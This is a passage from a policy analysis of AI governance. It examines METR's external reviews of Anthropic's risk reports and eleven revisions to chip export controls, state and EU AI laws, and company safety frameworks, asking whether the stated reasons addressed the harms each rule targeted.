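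The May review shows how detailed this checking can be. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also objected that the survey was small, and that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in response to such points.

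The reviews also have serious limits. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, and they call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR did make minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

In November METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently.

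*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close social ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic's veto in October strongly supports the point about authority. The charge of bias is harder to judge. METR has criticized Anthropic's evidence bluntly and in public, yet it has accepted the company's conclusion all three times. That may be because the risk was low, or because rejecting the conclusion would have been much more awkward than criticizing the evidence.

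METR was also judging how much risk there was, not how much Anthropic's policy had reduced it. If the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk would have been low whatever the policy required.

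## How rules were revised, and what reasons were given

Many AI rules have changed within two years of publication. Some changes follow new evidence about a harm, such as a finding that a chip helps weapons designers more than previously thought. Others happen because a new government has different aims. Officials may also accept both the evidence and the aim but decide that complying with the rule costs too much.

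The table lists 11 revisions. Its last column records whether the published reason addressed the harm stated in the old text, not whether the reason was good or sincere.

| Revision | Harm in the old text | What changed | Main reason given | Did the reason deal with that harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations, surveillance, military uses | The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it | Burdens on companies, lost innovation, offended allies | Barely |
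| Nvidia's H20 chip, April 2025 | Chinese weapons design and surveillance | Nvidia needed a license to sell it to China | The chip might go into a supercomputer | Yes |
| H20, July 2025 | The same | The government let sales resume | Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology | No |
| H200, January 2026 | The same | Case-by-case review replaced a presumption of denial | American technological superiority and leadership in AI | No |
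| California, SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) to SB 53 (2025) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Publication and reporting replaced a duty of care | SB 1047 judged models by their size and ignored how people used them | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act, March 2026 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | California's definition replaced New York's, and a ban on risky releases disappeared | A common standard with California | No |
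| Colorado's AI Act, 2025 and 2026 | Algorithmic discrimination | A delay, then a replacement | Costs to business, and doubts about the definition | Partly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | A later start for the duties | Technical standards weren't ready | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Severe harm from misuse and from automated AI research | General wording replaced some figures | Sharper definitions of the most serious threats | Only in general terms |
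| xAI, August 2025 | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | "May" replaced "would" | None | No |
| Anthropic, version 3, February 2026 | Catastrophic harm | Anthropic dropped its promises to pause alone | If it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace | Yes |

### The rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS based the AI Diffusion Rule on official threat assessments. For its list of dangers, it cited the US intelligence community's annual assessment from February 2024 and a Department of Homeland Security report from that April. The Homeland Security report found that AI might help both governments and other groups develop weapons of mass destruction. Someone who wanted to overturn the rule could have disputed those findings, or accepted them and argued that limiting chip exports wouldn't help.

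On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. On the danger, it promises to keep American technology away from "our adversaries" and announces guidance about Chinese AI models that run on American chips. The law firm Jenner & Block's analysis, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, quotes another official complaint, that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

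These could be good objections, because a rule can target a real harm and still be too burdensome. But that depends on how much harm the rule prevents, and Commerce gave no estimate of this.

Most American agencies would have had to explain the change more fully than Commerce did. In 2009 the US Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. If the new policy contradicts factual findings behind the old one, the agency must explain the change in more detail. Under that standard, Commerce might have had to explain why the intelligence assessment no longer justified the rule. But export rules are largely exempt from such court review, so nobody could sue to demand an explanation.

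Commerce tried to rescind the Diffusion Rule through a press release instead of the usual procedure for repealing a regulation. The web version said that the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said "initiated". The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 whether the release counted as a rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that it did. Commerce therefore had to submit its non-enforcement policy to Congress before it could take effect, and the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force.

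For a year and a half, companies had to plan around a regulation that nobody enforced, and they couldn't be sure which parts of the older rules still applied. In May 2026, BIS had to confirm that a 2023 license requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

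BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same regulation that restricted remote access to chips. The regulation also restored some limits on third countries, for a narrower reason. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will divert them. The Diffusion Rule had put all five in its large middle group. The new reason is easier to test, since investigators can check whether chips sold to Malaysia end up in China.

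BIS also deleted the control on model weights, the part of the Diffusion Rule for which the pathway to harm was clearest. By then AI models were far more capable than in January 2025, so the danger that amateurs could make weapons with a model's help remained. There was a case for dropping the control, since it did not cover open-weight models. But neither the 2025 press release nor BIS's release about the November rule mentions model weights.

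### From restricting the H20 to selling the H200

The US government changed its position on selling the H20 chip to China between April and July 2025, although the chip stayed the same. In April, Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the chip's fast connections had raised concerns about supercomputers. That concern went back to the 2022 rule, in which BIS linked Chinese supercomputers to nuclear weapons work.

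The April restriction looks like a late correction of BIS's 2023 decision to drop its cap on interconnect speed. Officials may also have concluded from DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, that Chinese companies could do more with weaker chips than previously assumed, but the government didn't publish a new assessment.

Chip sales to China resumed for a different reason. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded President Trump in person that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government wanted to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested that the decision endangered America's economic and military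 edge.

The two sides had different aims. Huang's argument leaves the worry about supercomputers unresolved, because a weapons laboratory could depend on American chips and still use them to design warheads. If the government had found the H20 useless for such work, that would have been a new threat assessment, which the government could have announced without revealing much.

Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the country's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips. If the United States wanted China to depend on American chips, the early results were bad. Even so, in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, as ArentFox Schiff recounts. Defenders of the policy could reply that Chinese companies might reject a weak chip and still come to rely on a strong one.

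BIS cited no threat assessment in the background to the H200 rule, but it claimed an exemption from a presidential order on deregulation, saying that the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". This is an odd description of a rule that makes it easier to sell advanced chips to China, and BIS supported it only with a general reference to American leadership in AI.

JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a legal commentary, lists three more practical goals for this rule and related import measures: supplying American data centers first, encouraging chipmaking in the United States, and profiting from sales to China. Tang and Tran explain that the chips must pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

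Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came closest to citing new facts when he said in its press release that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology". The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. His reason therefore supports the policy if the aim is to keep a general lead, but not if it is to hold back weapons design.

After the H20, BIS added a limit of 6,500 GB/s on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. This made the rule a fuller measure of what a chip can do than its predecessors, but the same document allowed China much better chips.

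### California's veto and New York's amendments

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting. Newsom could make the first objection because the bill stated the harm it targeted. If it had referred only to "safety", it would have been unclear whether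 small models posed the danger its sponsors had in mind.

California's next law, SB 53, hardly addressed Newsom's complaint. He signed it exactly a year after the veto. It kept the compute threshold and reserved its strictest duties for large developers, so a small company with a dangerous specialized model would escape both bills. SB 53 mainly changed what developers had to do, dropping the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the mandatory audit.

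Opposition from the industry therefore explains the difference between the two texts better than the veto message does. A more charitable explanation is that a law that mainly requires disclosure gives the public less assurance of safety, so gaps in its coverage are less misleading. After the veto, Newsom also appointed a group of experts, whose report supported both transparency and thresholds matched to a regulation's purpose. The legislature followed the recommendation on transparency much more closely than the one on thresholds.

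New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's text, without reconsidering the threat. The act originally covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, and smaller models distilled from them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions. Removing the cost minimum widened the law, but leaving out distilled models reopened a gap that the drafters had already closed.

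Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York and California to have a common standard. A common standard helps companies, but it isn't a reason to think that distilled models are safe or that 50 casualties is a better threshold than 100. New York got the lower casualty figure by adopting California's wording, so the change isn't evidence that the state had become more worried.

### Delays in Colorado and the European Union

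Colorado had to reopen its AI Act even though the law precisely named the harm it targeted, algorithmic discrimination. When Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, he was worried about the burden on the state's technology companies. He also objected that the definition of algorithmic discrimination covered discriminatory results whether or not anyone intended them, and he asked legislators to reconsider the definition before the law took effect.

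In a special session in August 2025, legislators couldn't agree on a rewrite and postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. They then replaced it with SB 26-189, a statute on automated decision-making technology. The Center for Data Innovation groups the new statute with rules that govern how people use a system rather than how developers build it.

Polis objected partly to how the law defined the harm. Civil rights lawyers have argued for decades over whether a neutral practice with unequal results counts as discrimination, and Colorado's legislature took a side in its definition. A vaguer definition might have postponed that argument until the first court case. Because the wording was precise, the argument came while legislators could still respond, though opponents also had a clear target. Businesses had a separate reason to complain, the law's vague duty of "reasonable care,"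 so the case doesn't show that the definition alone led legislators to reopen the law.

The European Union postponed some of the AI Act's requirements without disputing the harm they target. The Act's main requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, mainly because the technical standards telling companies how to comply weren't ready. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed a delay.

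The Commission's argument for delay, that standards were late, concerns what the EU AI Act requires companies to do. The Act was already fairly clear that biased hiring software could damage people's careers, but a company couldn't yet look up what counted as adequate testing. During the delay, a biased system can go on rejecting applicants, and the lack of standards does nothing to reduce that harm. Business groups had also pressed for lighter rules to help European companies compete, and the late standards gave the Commission a less divisive argument for the same result.

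### Rewriting safety frameworks

A company can change its safety framework whenever it likes, without a vote. SaferAI was grading 12 frameworks when two of the companies published new versions, so it could compare old and new wording. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists these changes among others:

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | Substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantially accelerating progress from "historical rates" |
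| Google DeepMind, weapons | Named "dual-use scientific protocols" and a self-replicating agent | Uplift in "reference scenarios" |
| Google DeepMind, safety cases | The company "will" update its argument that a model is safe | It "may" do so if monitoring shows a need |
| Google DeepMind, governance | Named three internal councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, outside experts | Committed to outside testing of its safeguards | "May" give vetted outside experts unredacted documents |
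| xAI, law enforcement | Would notify the authorities "immediately" | "May notify" them |

Google DeepMind's change from "2x" matters because the old wording had a fixed baseline, the pace of AI research in 2020–2024. Suppose research runs at 1.5 times that baseline in 2025 and twice that baseline in 2026. Under the old wording, the 2026 pace would reach the example figure of 2x. Under the new wording, the company could treat 2025 as part of the historical rate, compare 2026 with 2025, and find an increase of only a third.

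In the same version, Google DeepMind put more emphasis on harm "at severe scale" and said less about the abilities that would cause it. These changes removed a number that readers could check. Google DeepMind never defined "severe scale", so readers can't check whether a harm meets that description.

xAI's August 2025 framework still had its figures for deaths and damage, while its promises became optional. A precise severity threshold evidently doesn't keep the duties attached to it from weakening.

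SaferAI is cautious about what such changes prove. A company might simplify its public document while improving its internal practice, or might have learned that an earlier figure was wrong. Dropping "2x" would make sense if nobody could measure the pace of research well enough to use that figure. But neither company published a log explaining each change, so outsiders can't tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding. California now requires part of such a log. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the justification doesn't have to mention the harm.

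Anthropic made a bigger change in version 3 of its policy, published in February 2026, and explained it at length. It had described the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3 dropped the company's promises to pause regardless of whether competitors did. An earlier version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

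In its published reasoning about harm, Anthropic changed its view of what one company can achieve by stopping. It didn't claim that catastrophe had become less likely or less serious. The argument depends on three claims: that other developers would continue, that their protections would be weaker, and that Anthropic can do more good by staying at the frontier. The first would be less convincing if governments or competitors agreed to limits. The third is the hardest to check, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it because it earns its revenue from frontier models.

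The best-explained revision in the table is also one of the largest retreats from an earlier promise. Explaining a decision well makes it easier to criticize, but may also help a company defend abandoning a promise.

### Elections, lobbying and trade talks

The 2024 presidential election is the simplest explanation for the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. President Biden's administration issued the rule in its last week, and the next administration discarded it within four months, calling it "ill-conceived". Officials who thought the rule was bad policy could discard it without new intelligence. The election can't explain the reversal on the H20, because the same president restricted the chip and then allowed its export three months later.

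The timing of the H20 reversal is consistent with both lobbying and trade talks. Huang met the president shortly before the decision. China could threaten American industry by limiting exports of rare earths, metals used in many magnets and electronics. Phenomenal World reports that critics suspected the reversal was meant to win concessions from Beijing. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* had noted earlier that the replacement for the Diffusion Rule might become part of tariff negotiations. The two causes are hard to separate, because a president who wanted a trade deal would have welcomed the argument that selling chips was also good for security.

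The chip controls also offer some evidence of how coalitions behave when their members have different aims. In March 2025, when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American hardware. Phenomenal World describes an alliance between security officials, who wanted to contain China, and technology executives, who could accept the controls while business was good. The alliance split within months, once the companies saw more profit in selling to China.

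The theory of incompletely theorized agreements predicts roughly this for people who support a duty for different reasons. But BIS had stated a military harm in 2022, and that didn't keep the alliance together. Its members had never agreed on how much money preventing the harm was worth, and the text didn't settle that.

The November 2026 rule also had political causes. BIS filed it 13 days after the midterm elections, when, according to Morrison Foerster, people were predicting intense oversight by Congress. Officials expecting hostile questions about chips for China had a good reason to look strict. A long regulation takes more than 13 days to write, so the elections more likely affected its timing than its content. BIS described the harm much more fully in this rule than in the H200 rule, perhaps because of renewed concern about weapons, or because officials find it easier to describe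 a danger when they are tightening a rule than when they are loosening one.

### Easy revisions and good revisions

The time taken to revise a rule did not by itself determine how well the revision worked. Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in one day but left companies uncertain for 18 months. BIS took about a year to revise its first chip limits, and Nvidia was still able to design the H20 to fit within the revised limits. California's legislature also took a year to replace SB 1047, and two other states then adopted the replacement's text.

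The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has been stable by comparison. The Center for Data Innovation traces it from the 2023 executive order through the three state laws to a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, and finds no strong technical basis for it. So many officials may have copied the number because they didn't know what it was for and had little reason to choose a different one. However, the EU gave a reason for its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and hadn't changed it by August 2026 either, so stating a reason doesn't guarantee a prompt revision.

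Some laws include a procedure for updating such numbers. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of Parliament, and the AI Act requires it to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. California's procedure is weaker because its Department of Technology will only give yearly advice, and the legislature has to make any change.

The Center for Data Innovation argues that the legal definition of "frontier" must be updated over time. No model on the market had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the executive order first used that threshold, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also get strong abilities from less training, so the threshold may miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. The Center for Data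 Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on "capabilities relevant to the risks these laws are intended to address".

This proposal sensibly bases revisions on the stated harm, but the Center also wants the category to stay small, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose that in 2027 three models can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and that by 2030 there are 200. A definition limited to the most advanced models would drop the original three as better ones appeared, although they would be just as useful to a terrorist as before. A definition based on the danger would cover all 200, and the law would apply to far more developers than its drafters expected.

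California instructs the department to keep the term "frontier model" for models at the frontier of AI development, and to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training begins. An official could follow those instructions and recommend raising the threshold to 10<sup>27</sup>, even if smaller models had just become able to help build the weapons listed in the law. The legislature could prevent this by also asking the department each year whether any model below the threshold can do one of the three things in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.
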